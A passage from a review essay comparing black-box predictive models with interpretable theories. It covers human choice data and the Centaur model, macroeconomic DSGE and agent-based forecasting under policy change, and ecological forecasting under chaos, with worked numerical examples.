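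The best neural version of expected utility trails a network with no built-in theory by 3.4 percentage points, and the mixture closes most of that gap. The flexible models needed a lot of data to outperform theories written by people, which tended to predict better with samples as small as those in earlier experiments. We would expect this crossover from the error formula, and it suggests that theories of choice have stayed simple partly because psychologists had little data.

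### Learning the dataset's biases

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, asked whether networks like these had learned how people choose or only how one group chose. Peterson and colleagues had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thomas and colleagues compared a version of that dataset containing over 13,000 problems to a laboratory study of 150 problems at two Israeli universities. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on both. Because 150 problems are too few to train a network, they first trained the laboratory network on choices simulated by a psychological model.

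| Network trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7.3 points | 16.6 points |
| Online choices | 13.9 points | 11.4 points |

The errors are root-mean-square differences between the predicted and actual percentages of people choosing a gamble, calculated from the paper's squared errors. Each network did worse on the other dataset's choices. If both datasets reflected the same behaviour, the network trained on far more data should have predicted the laboratory choices well.

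The largest differences were on problems where one gamble was clearly better. The better gamble usually received between 84% and 100% of choices in the laboratory, and between 62% and 97% online. Thomas and colleagues suspected that many online participants were paying little attention. They adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that 27.6% of online participants guessed, and by multiplying the log-odds for the rest by 0.62 to make their choices less consistent. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% will choose the better gamble, the adjustments lower the figure to 76%. They reduced the error on online choices from 16.6 to 12.4 points, closing more than half of the gap.

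Part of the apparent discovery about human choice may therefore reflect distracted workers. Some of Peterson and colleagues' results still stand, since they repeated their main findings with new participants on 1,000 further problems. But testing the model on held-out problems could not have revealed the bias, because the choices on those problems came from the same online participants. Someone who could interpret the model might have noticed that it predicted that people would turn down obviously better offers. Thomas and colleagues found this pattern by using concepts from economics. A popular program for explaining trained networks did not lead them to it in any straightforward way.

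### Centaur

Each of these models handles one kind of task, so Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model for many, called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions and everything each participant saw and did. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next response. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted only a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

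On participants left out of the training data, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 per response, where lower is better. Established cognitive models, each applied to the kind of task it was designed for, scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the person's response, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

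The comparison between Centaur and the cognitive models probably overstates how much better Centaur understands the tasks. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everyone, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person. Centaur's predictions use the participant's earlier responses, so they can reflect that person's habits. In two experiments, the team also had Centaur predict each response without the participant's other responses as input, and it did only about as well as the cognitive models.

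Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data in three ways:

- **A new cover story.** Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. In a version with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, the cognitive model 0.61 and Llama 0.63.
- **A new structure.** Psych-101 has games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-machine game, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98. Random guessing would score 1.10, so the parameters fitted to a two-machine game were of little use here.
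- **A new domain.** The team had kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101. On questions from a law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, with no cognitive model to compare.

For risky choice, however, Liang reports that black boxes beat economic models on lotteries like those they had trained on but did worse on different lotteries. This is compatible with Centaur's result because those black boxes had trained only on lotteries. Centaur started from a model trained on a large amount of human writing and was then trained on 160 experiments, so a new task was more likely to resemble something in its training data.

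### Predicting the next choice and generating behaviour

Predicting someone's next choice from their actual past is easier than simulating them from the start. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. Suppose a player chooses the first machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, but it never switches machines if it plays the game itself.

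Namazova and colleagues found some of this weakness in Centaur. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, not people, so this result alone is weak evidence about human behaviour.

Their other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a cognitive model, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more with six choices left. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur's training data did not include this test, and a specialised model both predicted and simulated people's choices better. Centaur kept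 using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues, who had already argued that simulation is a much stronger test than prediction, reported better results. In their simulations of the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. They compared total rewards and an estimate of how much each player valued information, whereas Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices as the game went on. A model can match people's totals and still play differently during the game, but the disagreement about exploration is unresolved.

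Simulation matters more for a world model because, when the model is used to evaluate a plan that nobody has carried out, there is no record of how people responded. The model has to rely on its own earlier predictions instead, and Namazova and colleagues found Centaur weakest under this condition.

### Whether Centaur is a theory

*Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but makes three objections to Centaur. The first is that Binz and colleagues did not test it severely. A high average score does not show whether the model reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to decide between theories. The second is that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human minds. People forget earlier rounds of an experiment, for example, while a language model has all of them in its input. As a result, Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to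 an experiment or when given absurd instructions. The third is that even a perfect imitation of human behaviour would not explain anything.

Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, agree with the last point and describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They note that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 draft, but softened the claim in the published version. There, Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, and use it to help derive a readable model of one experiment.

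A 2026 critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examines the spaceship task, in which a player's first choice usually leads to one planet but sometimes to the other. Some players repeat any first choice that ended in a reward. Others plan, taking into account whether the reward came by the usual route. In simulations by Binz and colleagues, Centaur produced both kinds of player and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to those among people. The critique accepts this match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where a first choice will lead.

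If we just want forecasts, the missing mechanism matters only when it causes errors. The objection about implausible behaviour is more serious for safety because it concerns what happens outside the training data. An auditor can use a planning model to work out what happens if the routes change, but with Centaur the auditor has to run the new case and then find people to compare the result with.

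### Why people are hard to model

People remember a great deal, and most theories compress it. The standard model of learning from rewards, which both teams used as a comparison for Centaur, keeps one number $V$ for each option and updates it after every reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of 50%, and the one five choices earlier has a weight of 1.6%. A player who notices that a machine pays out every sixth time is using information that the model has almost entirely discarded. In a reward-learning study discussed later, under hybrid models, a theory scored 60.6% and a neural network scored 68.3%. But a model that keeps the whole history needs far more data, since seven coin flips have 128 possible histories and twenty have more than a million.

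Context also changes what people do. Peterson and colleagues found that the value of a gamble depends on the alternative, and Thomas and colleagues found that people chose differently online than in a laboratory. A theory can include any one of these influences, but nobody has a full list of them, and a model fitted in one setting may give no sign that it is missing an influence that matters in another.

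Differences between individuals limit the accuracy of any model that ignores them. In the Zurich data, even the table of average answers had 63% of the naive rule's error, mostly because students gave different answers to the same lottery. Reducing the error further requires information about the person. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 largely lacks details such as age, personality and income, and that its participants come mainly from rich Western countries.

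Finally, people can react to being predicted. In the coin-flip experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues told participants they would be paid only if a program could not recognise their flips as human. This gave them a reason to be unpredictable, but simple theories still predicted their next flip better than chance. Prediction is harder when people can see the forecast and react to it. Suppose 80% of drivers take the motorway before an app starts forecasting that share publicly. After the launch, the share is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the forecast. If the app announces 80%, only 32% will take the motorway. A forecast of 50% would come true, but to find it the app needs a model of how drivers respond to forecasts, and records from before its launch contain no examples of such responses.

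## Forecasting economies and the effects of policy

Many central banks use models of the economy in which every equation describes something an economist can name, such as a household's decision to save. The standard kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It is dynamic because it follows the economy through time, stochastic because random shocks disturb the economy, and general equilibrium because prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once.

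### How a DSGE model works

A household in the model decides how much to work, spend and save, with an eye to the future. If its plan is the best available, it cannot gain by moving a little spending from this quarter to the next. Xu includes this condition in the simplest of the economies discussed below:

$$c_t^{-\sigma} = \beta\, R_t\, \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[c_{t+1}^{-\sigma}\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption, $R_t$ is the return on savings after inflation, $\beta$ is the weight the household puts on next quarter compared with this one, and $\sigma$ measures how much the household dislikes swings in consumption. Xu sets $\beta$ to 0.99 and $\sigma$ to 2. If savings earn 2% a quarter and the future is certain, consumption grows by $\sqrt{0.99 \times 1.02} - 1$, about 0.5% a quarter. A higher interest rate therefore makes the household spend less now and more later.

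Firms turn capital $k$ and hours of work $h$ into output, $y_t = a_t k_{t-1}^{0.33} h_t^{0.67}$, so 1% more hours yields about 0.67% more output. They hire until another hour of work would cost as much as it brings in. Market clearing requires that someone buys everything firms produce, $y_t = c_t + i_t + g_t$, where $i$ is investment and $g$ is government spending.

Models of monetary policy add firms that find it costly to change prices, and a rule for the central bank. In Xu's version, with every quantity measured as a percentage deviation from its normal level, the interest rate follows

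$$r_t = 0.8\,r_{t-1} + 0.2\,(1.5\,\pi_t + 0.125\,y_t)$$

If inflation goes one point above target, the central bank raises the interest rate by 0.3 points at once, and by a total of 1.5 points eventually if inflation stays there. The model also includes shocks to productivity, government spending and the interest rate. A productivity shock is typically about 1%, and 90% of it carries over into the next quarter.

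Households' decisions today depend on what they expect to happen tomorrow, which depends on what everyone will then expect about the day after. The modeller therefore uses a computer to find decision rules under which people's expectations match what the model produces. These rules determine the economy's next state from any current state, policy and shock, so the solved DSGE model is a world model.

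Many later models build on the version by Smets and Wouters (2007), which has 46 equations, 29 structural parameters and seven kinds of shock. Its additions include consumption habits, costs of changing investment, and prices and wages that adjust only occasionally (Chib, Tan and Zhang, 2025, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*).

An economist can trace the effects of an interest rate cut through a model like this. Saving becomes less attractive, households spend more, firms hire to meet the demand, wages rise, and prices follow. Someone who doubts a step can find the equation behind it and compare its parameter with other evidence, such as how often shops change their prices. This makes the model interpretable in the sense used here, although, as Breiman warned, an economist can understand the model's households without understanding real ones.

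### How accurate the forecasts are

Forecasters usually report a model's error as a ratio to that of a naive rule, most often one that predicts next period's figure will equal the latest one. A ratio of 0.8 means the model's error is 20% smaller than the naive rule's, and a ratio above 1 means the model did worse. The main statistical alternative to a DSGE model is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. A VAR with seven variables and four past quarters has 203 coefficients, few of which mean much on their own.

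Smets and Wouters reported that their model could compete with statistical models of this kind. Later evaluations did not find a clear advantage. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) cites Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) for the view that DSGE models are no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks beyond one quarter ahead. Using the theory reduces accuracy little here, mainly because the alternatives are not very accurate either.

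Machine learning has forecast inflation better than the naive rule of assuming no change, but not at every horizon. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) tests models that use news coverage of monetary policy as an input. Their errors were roughly 0.6 to 0.7 times the naive error at two and six quarters ahead. At four quarters the ratios were between 0.96 and 1.06, and no model was significantly better than the naive rule. Penalised linear regressions did about as well as tree-based methods and neural networks, which are harder to interpret.

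For output growth, every model in the same study beat the naive rule at every horizon, with ratios of 0.64 to 0.77. The naive rule is easy to beat here because growth is volatile, so the latest figure is a poor guide to the next. If each quarter's growth were unrelated to the last, always forecasting the long-run average would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, without using any information about the current state of the economy.

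Inflation is more persistent, which makes the naive rule hard to beat. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), the rule performed surprisingly well against several VARs and a type of random forest, for the United States and the euro area at horizons of up to a year. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) reports that a flexible nonlinear model of US inflation did better than its benchmark, but only about as well as the best linear model of the same family. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), however, describes earlier work in which random forests were substantially better than linear models of inflation, especially at intermediate horizons, though it calls the overall evidence mixed.

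Chib and colleagues tested a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on US data from late 2017 to mid-2025. They divided each variable's range into ten bins, and the model had to predict which bin the next quarter's figure would fall into. Random guessing would be right in about three of the 31 quarters.

| Variable | VAR, correct quarters | Transformer, correct quarters |
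|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 of 31 | 4 of 31 |
| Inflation | 6 of 31 | 6 of 31 |
| Interest rate | 15 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Hours worked | 25 of 31 | 25 of 31 |

Both models did well only on the interest rate and hours worked, which change slowly. The study did not include a no-change forecast, which would probably have done well on them too. For output growth, the transformer gave the right bin a typical probability of 10.2%, barely above the 10% from guessing. The VAR gave it 3.3%, because it often put high probability on the wrong bins in a period that included the pandemic.

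The complete dataset used by Chib and colleagues, from 1947 to 2025, has only 312 quarters, which limits what a flexible model can learn.

### Agent-based models

Agent-based models simulate many households and firms that follow simple rules, without requiring markets to balance or anyone's plan to be the best possible. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) describes software for one such model, which can represent Austria with around 8 million agents. Its households and firms forecast by extending recent trends and must search for trading partners, so some goods may go unsold. An earlier study found the model's short-term forecasts competitive with those of VAR and DSGE models.

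Jaraiz built a much smaller model, with about 2,000 workers and 340 firms. Its main input is a table of what each of 64 industries buys from the others. Firms start up when they see unmet demand, adjust prices by half a percent a month and close when their wealth falls below zero. Jaraiz fitted no parameters to past growth. For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the model's forecasts of growth one year ahead were off by an average of 1.22 percentage points. For advanced economies, the International Monetary Fund's forecasts are typically off by about 1.3 points, and the average of private forecasts by about 1.0.

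In the five Austrian years without a crisis, the error was only 0.42 points, but a forecaster does not know in advance which years those will be. The model also did badly elsewhere, overestimating growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.8 in France. Jaraiz could at least look for the cause in the model's rules, and attributes the bias to Germany's dependence on exports and to how household wealth feeds back into spending.

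The rules of an agent-based model are therefore easier to understand than their effects. Anyone can understand the rule for setting prices, but even the model's author has to run the simulation to learn how changing that rule affects employment.

### The Lucas critique

The forecasts so far have assumed that policy stays much the same. Someone choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it changed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to past data are unreliable for predicting this, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, their expectations change, and the old relationships may no longer hold.

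Suppose unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $u$ is the unemployment rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect. For thirty years the central bank aims for 2% inflation. Inflation varies randomly between 0% and 4%, and people sensibly expect 2%. The records then fit the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ exactly. A regression or a neural network would find this line and predict held-out years perfectly.

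The government now asks for less unemployment, and the bank raises its inflation target to 6%. According to the fitted line, unemployment will fall to 3%. It may do so for a while, but people soon notice that inflation is around 6% and start to expect it. Once inflation no longer surprises them, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country is left with three times its earlier inflation. More data from the first thirty years would not have prevented this error, because expected inflation never varied during that period.

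A model with a separate equation for expectations could have predicted this. More generally, Xu describes how a structural model keeps the parameters for tastes and technology separate from the policy rule, so an economist can replace the rule, leave the rest unchanged and solve the model again. The economist must solve it again because households' decisions depend on the whole future course of policy. A model fitted to data from one policy learns the policy rule and households' responses to it in combination, and cannot separate the two.

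The critique is an argument for models that represent the right causes, and basing a model on theory does not guarantee that it will. In the example, the 0.5 could also change, perhaps because firms reprice more often once inflation is high. A DSGE model that treats the frequency of price changes as fixed would then repeat the mistake in its underlying assumptions. The critique is also not an argument against learning. A model trained on records from many different policies might discover the role of expectations, if such records existed.

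### Learned models under new policies

Xu used DSGE models to create such records. DSGE-Gym, a benchmark released in July 2026, contains eight simulated economies with between 11 and 230 variables. A learned model receives the current state and the coming shocks and must predict the next quarter. Errors are measured in units of each variable's ordinary variation.

The learned models had errors of about 0.004 to 0.08 on states like those in their training data, which covered ordinary conditions. Under shocks five times the usual size, the errors of the most flexible designs rose to between about 3 and 4. Simpler models often had smaller errors under these shocks. In the smallest economy, the error was 0.25 for a linear formula, 0.38 for a basic neural network and 3.8 for a transformer. The flexible designs did almost as badly in an entirely linear version of the European Central Bank's model,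 so complicated dynamics cannot fully explain their failure.

Xu then trained the same designs on an equal amount of data from a wider range of conditions, including rare shocks and different policies. The table shows their errors in the smallest economy after government spending rises from about 20% to 25% of output and shocks to that spending last longer.

| Learned model | Trained on ordinary conditions | Trained on wide conditions |
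|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Basic neural network | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent network | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 |

Xu reports that wide training cut the error by a factor of 10 to 280 where a new policy moved the economy to states it had not visited before. In one such economy, where the government makes it cheaper to start a firm, the linear formula's error fell by a factor of about 670. Wide training made little difference under other policies. A central bank that reacts more strongly to inflation keeps the economy closer to its usual state, where the original training data were adequate. Errors there were already below 0.3, and wide training raised them slightly for some flexible models.

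Wide training also made the models less accurate in ordinary conditions. In two economies with slow-moving quantities, such as the stock of carbon in the atmosphere, it generally made the flexible models less accurate under extreme shocks as well. Simplified theory was also unreliable under extreme shocks. A linear approximation to the smallest DSGE model had an error of 0.80, twice that of the basic neural network.

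The policies in the test also lay within the range of the wide training data, so the learned models did not have to extrapolate to them. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps a model to have seen similar policies in training. Xu has not yet compared the DSGE data with equally varied data from a source without economic theory. Such data might work equally well.

More importantly, a DSGE also supplied the correct answers, so the extra training data were bound to be right. DSGE-Gym therefore cannot show that DSGE models describe real economies. Xu acknowledges that, for a real economy, such data could be "confidently wrong" in exactly the conditions where nobody can check them.

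Chib and colleagues offer a limited test on real data. Nine-tenths of their transformer's training examples came from a DSGE fitted to US figures for 1947 to 1959. When they reduced that share to one-tenth, the transformer got the interest rate right in 18 quarters instead of 22, and most of its other forecasts also worsened. The forecast probabilities for hours worked improved, possibly because the theory is wrong about hours. Data generated from theory can evidently help predict a real economy one quarter ahead, though predicting the effects of a new policy is harder.

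### Transfer between groups of people

The evidence that theories carry over to new conditions is stronger for a smaller problem, how people value lotteries. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two black-box models, a random forest and kernel regression, which relies on similar past cases.

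For predictions within a group, each black box had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though the margin was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error on the second group by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to that group. In the best 5% of cases, this ratio was about 1.02 or less for both prospect theory and the random forest. In the worst 5%, it exceeded 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. A user worried about large errors in a new group would therefore choose prospect theory, even though the random forest performs better on average in the group it was fitted to.

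The black boxes transferred much worse to new lotteries than to new people. Andrews and colleagues tested this with data from 30 countries where participants had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. If the forest's earlier errors came from memorising quirks of one group of people, it should still have transferred badly between these countries, but the spread of errors was nearly identical for all the models.

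A simplified example from the paper illustrates why. Suppose the only training example is a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this with a suitable degree of risk aversion, and a decision tree can fit it by always predicting $3. Suppose people then value a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise at $11. The fitted theory predicts just under $11, because it assumes the same attitude to risk applies to all prizes, while the tree still predicts $3.

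The random forest did worst when its training data were least varied. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. Andrews and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the results, in which the forest's error is about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of those groups and 1.4 times otherwise. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap between the two models, so a black-box model trained on sufficiently varied data might close it.

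Valuing a lottery in a laboratory is much simpler than running an economy, but Liang points to a similar result for actual policy. A 2019 study by Gechter and colleagues examined programmes that pay cash to families who meet certain conditions. It found that structural models gave better recommendations than black-box models on how to run these programmes in new places.

### Economic world models and missing data

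Varied data are harder to find for a whole economy than for lotteries. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming et al., November 2026) explains why nobody can yet learn an economy from recordings the way AI developers learn the physics of a scene from video. A video densely records everything in view at once, whereas economic datasets rarely record households, firms and markets together. A survey may show that a family cut its spending, with no matching record of how local shops and employers responded. The effects of a policy may also take months or years to appear, and by then institutions may have changed.

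Mi and colleagues therefore used machine learning only for the part of their model with enough data. They trained neural networks on US household surveys to predict how families change their spending and working hours, with 32,401 pairs of interviews for spending alone. For firms, banks and government, they used standard economic equations, with parameters set from only five years of annual national figures, 2015 to 2019.

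The predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. But a forecast of no change would also have produced some of this overlap, because each prediction starts from what the household spent earlier. Changes in individual behaviour were much harder to predict. For spending, the errors were 88% as large as those from always predicting the average change. For hours, they were 94% as large.

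The model's one-year forecasts of total US output, consumption and capital in 2024 were all within 0.8% of the actual levels. This is respectable but not unusual, since output normally changes by only a few percent a year and private forecasters are typically off by about one percentage point. In forecasts running from 2014, the model did not predict the 2020 recession. Its error for yearly output growth in 2020 to 2024 was 2.71 percentage points, slightly worse than the 2.66 of the only other model tested, a 1999 model by the economist Mark Gertler. It was considerably better at predicting the levels of output, consumption and capital.

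Mi and colleagues also used the two models to simulate a government that borrows heavily at first and less later. In both models, consumption rose and investment fell, but output fell by 0.49% in Gertler's model, where the capital stock shrank, and rose by 0.10% in the new one, where it did not. There is no record of how the US economy would have responded to this policy, so the researchers cannot tell which model is right. Comparing the models' past forecasting errors would not settle the question either.

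They also had a language model use the new model to plan tax policy, by proposing policies, simulating each one and choosing among the results. With a simulated epidemic in 2020, GDP in 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose taxes without simulating them first. But that GDP was also simulated, in the same economic model the planner had used to choose its policies. If the model overestimates how much more people work when taxes fall, that error will lead the planner to favour tax cuts and will also raise its score.

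## Forecasting ecosystems

Ecologists also forecast with mechanistic models. The fishery's logistic equation covers a single species, and a model of predation adds a second one and a term for each one's effect on the other. For hares, $N$, and lynx, $P$, a simple version is

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + rN_t\left(1 - \frac{N_t}{K}\right) - aN_tP_t \qquad\qquad P_{t+1} = P_t + b\,aN_tP_t - mP_t$$

Each lynx eats a fraction $a$ of the hares in a year, each hare eaten adds $b$ lynx, and a fraction $m$ of the lynx die. Suppose there are 1,000 hares and 20 lynx, with $r = 0.4$, $K = 2{,}000$, $a = 0.01$, $b = 0.05$ and $m = 0.5$. The hares gain 200 and lose 200, and the lynx gain 10 and lose 10, so neither population changes. With 30 lynx instead, the hares fall to 900 in the first year, and the lynx start to decline in the second.

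Catford, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Mechanisms Required to Predict Grass Community Composition*, modelled grasses that compete for soil nitrogen. In their equation, each grass grows towards the weight it would reach alone, minus the weight it loses to better competitors. Suppose a grass would reach 100 grams per square metre alone, and a better competitor weighs 60 grams. If the two have the same nitrogen content and overlap by half in rooting depth, height and growing season, the weaker grass settles at 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 70 grams.

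Each of these terms is easy to understand, but their number grows quickly. Paquet and Barraquand point out in *Assessing species interactions using integrated predator-prey models* that a model with $q$ species or age classes may need up to $q^2$ interaction parameters. A model with nine species could therefore need 81.

### Forecasting from similar moments in the past

Empirical dynamic modelling, a method that the ecologist George Sugihara helped to develop, needs no growth rates or interaction parameters. It searches the record for the moments that most resemble the present and averages what happened after each one, giving closer matches more weight. Take five years of records for a fish stock, in thousands of tonnes:

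| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 50.0 | 92.5 | 25.7 | 70.6 | 76.8 |

The closest match to year 5 is year 4, which differs by 6.2 and led to a stock of 76.8. The next closest is year 2, which differs by 15.7 and led to 25.7. A common rule gives each match a weight of $e^{-d/d_1}$, where $d$ is its difference from year 5 and $d_1$ is the smallest difference. Year 4 then gets 82% of the total weight and year 2 gets 18%, so the forecast for year 6 is about 67.7. The stocks in this example come from the equation $N_{t+1} = 3.7N_t(1 - N_t/100)$, which gives 65.9 for year 6.

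Real applications usually match a run of recent values, because a rising stock of 70 may have a different future from a falling stock of 70. The recent path can also contain information about species that nobody counted. For example, if hares decline when food is plentiful, there may be many lynx.

Mason, Berrington de Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization*, built a tool that displays the matches and lets the user remove any of them. In their example, an official forecasting US deaths in September 2019 sees that one match comes from 2014 and removes it, because the number of deaths tends to rise over the years. A person can follow and check this method, so it is interpretable in the sense used here, even though it contains no mechanism. But it needs a lot of data and works poorly when a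 trend moves the system into conditions with no close match in the record.

Sugihara's team applied the method to sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that the method predicted the 2014 run more precisely than any other. The method also showed that sea surface temperature helps to predict salmon numbers, although the two have no simple correlation. One year's run is a small test, but simulations allow many more tests.

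### When the correct model forecasts badly

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated populations, fitted models with the same equations that had generated the data, and compared their forecasts with those of methods that assume no equation. The fitted parameters were often far from the true ones, and the models forecast poorly even though their equations were correct. A form of empirical dynamic modelling gave the best short-term forecasts, even when it used data on only one variable from a larger system.

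The simplest of the four simulated models was the equation from the five-year example, with $r = 3.7$ and $K = 1$. Each simulation ran for 100 steps, the first 50 for fitting and the rest for testing. Random variation changed the population by about 0.5% at each step, and measurement error changed each observation by about 20%.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, blamed the fitting method. At this growth rate the population is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two populations grow until their paths have nothing to do with each other. A simulation with the right parameters therefore soon loses track of the data. If the data and the simulation both vary around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and are no longer related, the typical difference between them is

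$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 1.41\,\sigma$$

A model that keeps the population at its average is off by only $\sigma$. Over a long record, the right parameters can therefore fit worse than wrong ones that keep the population steady. In Hartig and Dormann's simulations, the original method underestimated growth rates and counted the population swings missing from the fitted model as measurement error.

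To remedy this, Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 observations into ten runs of five and let each run have its own starting value, so that errors had little time to grow. On 50 simulated datasets, this gave nearly unbiased estimates of the growth rate and forecasts only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. The short-term forecasts also beat the published results for the model-free methods, which they did not run themselves. They tested only the simplest of the four models and conjectured that the remedy would work for the others.

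In their answer, *The "true model" myth* (2013), Perretti and colleagues objected that ecologists never have the true equation. They simulated a population with a slightly different growth curve:

$$N_{t+1} = rN_t\left(1 - \left(\frac{N_t}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right)$$

With $\theta = 1$ this is the logistic equation. They set $\theta$ to 4, which moves the peak of the curve from 50% to 67% of $K$, and fitted the ordinary logistic equation using Hartig and Dormann's remedy. The estimates were again biased towards steady populations, and the forecast errors were substantially larger than those of empirical dynamic modelling. There was no measurement error, and the fit looked successful on the usual diagnostics.

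Hartig and Dormann seem to be right that the correct logistic model can forecast well with a better fitting method. Perretti and colleagues also seem to be right that this helps little when the equation is only roughly correct. In terms of the earlier error formula, the correct model had no misfit but a large estimation error. A true and readable model can therefore predict badly if nobody can estimate its parameters accurately. An auditor has to check how the parameter values were estimated, as well as whether every term describes a real process.

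A later reply, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, argues for equations because a modeller can check them for failure, whereas the reliability of a model-free forecast is unknown. The misleading diagnostics in the $\theta$ experiment weaken this argument. Users of empirical dynamic modelling can also check a forecast by seeing how far the closest past state is from the present one.

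Small mechanistic models sometimes predict real data better than larger statistical models do. *The last word on the Canadian lynx series* (Gelman, 2012) describes a predator–prey model that Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted to 80 years of lynx records and tested on the next 34. Its root-mean-square error was 1,480, compared with 1,600 for a standard statistical model with more than twice as many parameters. Reilly and Zeringue used mild prior information about plausible parameter values, which helps when the data alone do not determine them.

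### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Chaos also limits how far ahead any model can predict. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, define the forecast horizon as the point at which forecasts stop being good enough to use. In a chaotic system, a small initial error $\delta_0$ grows on average like $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If a user can tolerate an error of up to $\Delta$, the horizon is roughly

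$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

For the logistic model with $r = 3.7$, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per year. A manager who knows the stock to within 1% of $K$ and can tolerate an error of 20% has a horizon of about $\ln(20)/0.35$, or 8.6 years. Counting the fish ten times more precisely adds only 6.6 years. If $\lambda$ is negative, errors shrink and the horizon has no such limit. The earlier fishery had a negative $\lambda$ near a full stock. Its growth rate of 0.4 corresponds to $r = 1.4$ in this version of the equation, far below the value of about 3.57 at which chaos begins.

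The formula assumes that the model's only error is in its starting point. When Petchey and colleagues simulated a different chaotic population model, the correlation between forecast and truth fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within 30 generations. It fell sooner if the growth rate was uncertain, and sooner still if chance affected individual births and deaths. They also cite a laboratory plankton community that was predictable for only 15 to 30 days. Some useful forecasts are still possible despite chaos. For example, researchers have predicted the timing of influenza peaks up to seven weeks ahead.

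More complex black-box models do not necessarily get closer to the limit. In the simulations in *Machine Learning for predicting chaotic systems* (2024), simple methods did significantly better than complex machine learning models. But the rankings depended heavily on the set-up. One method based on Gaussian processes, which interpolate smoothly between data points, ranked in the middle when observations were evenly spaced and first when they were not.

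### Why simple baselines often win

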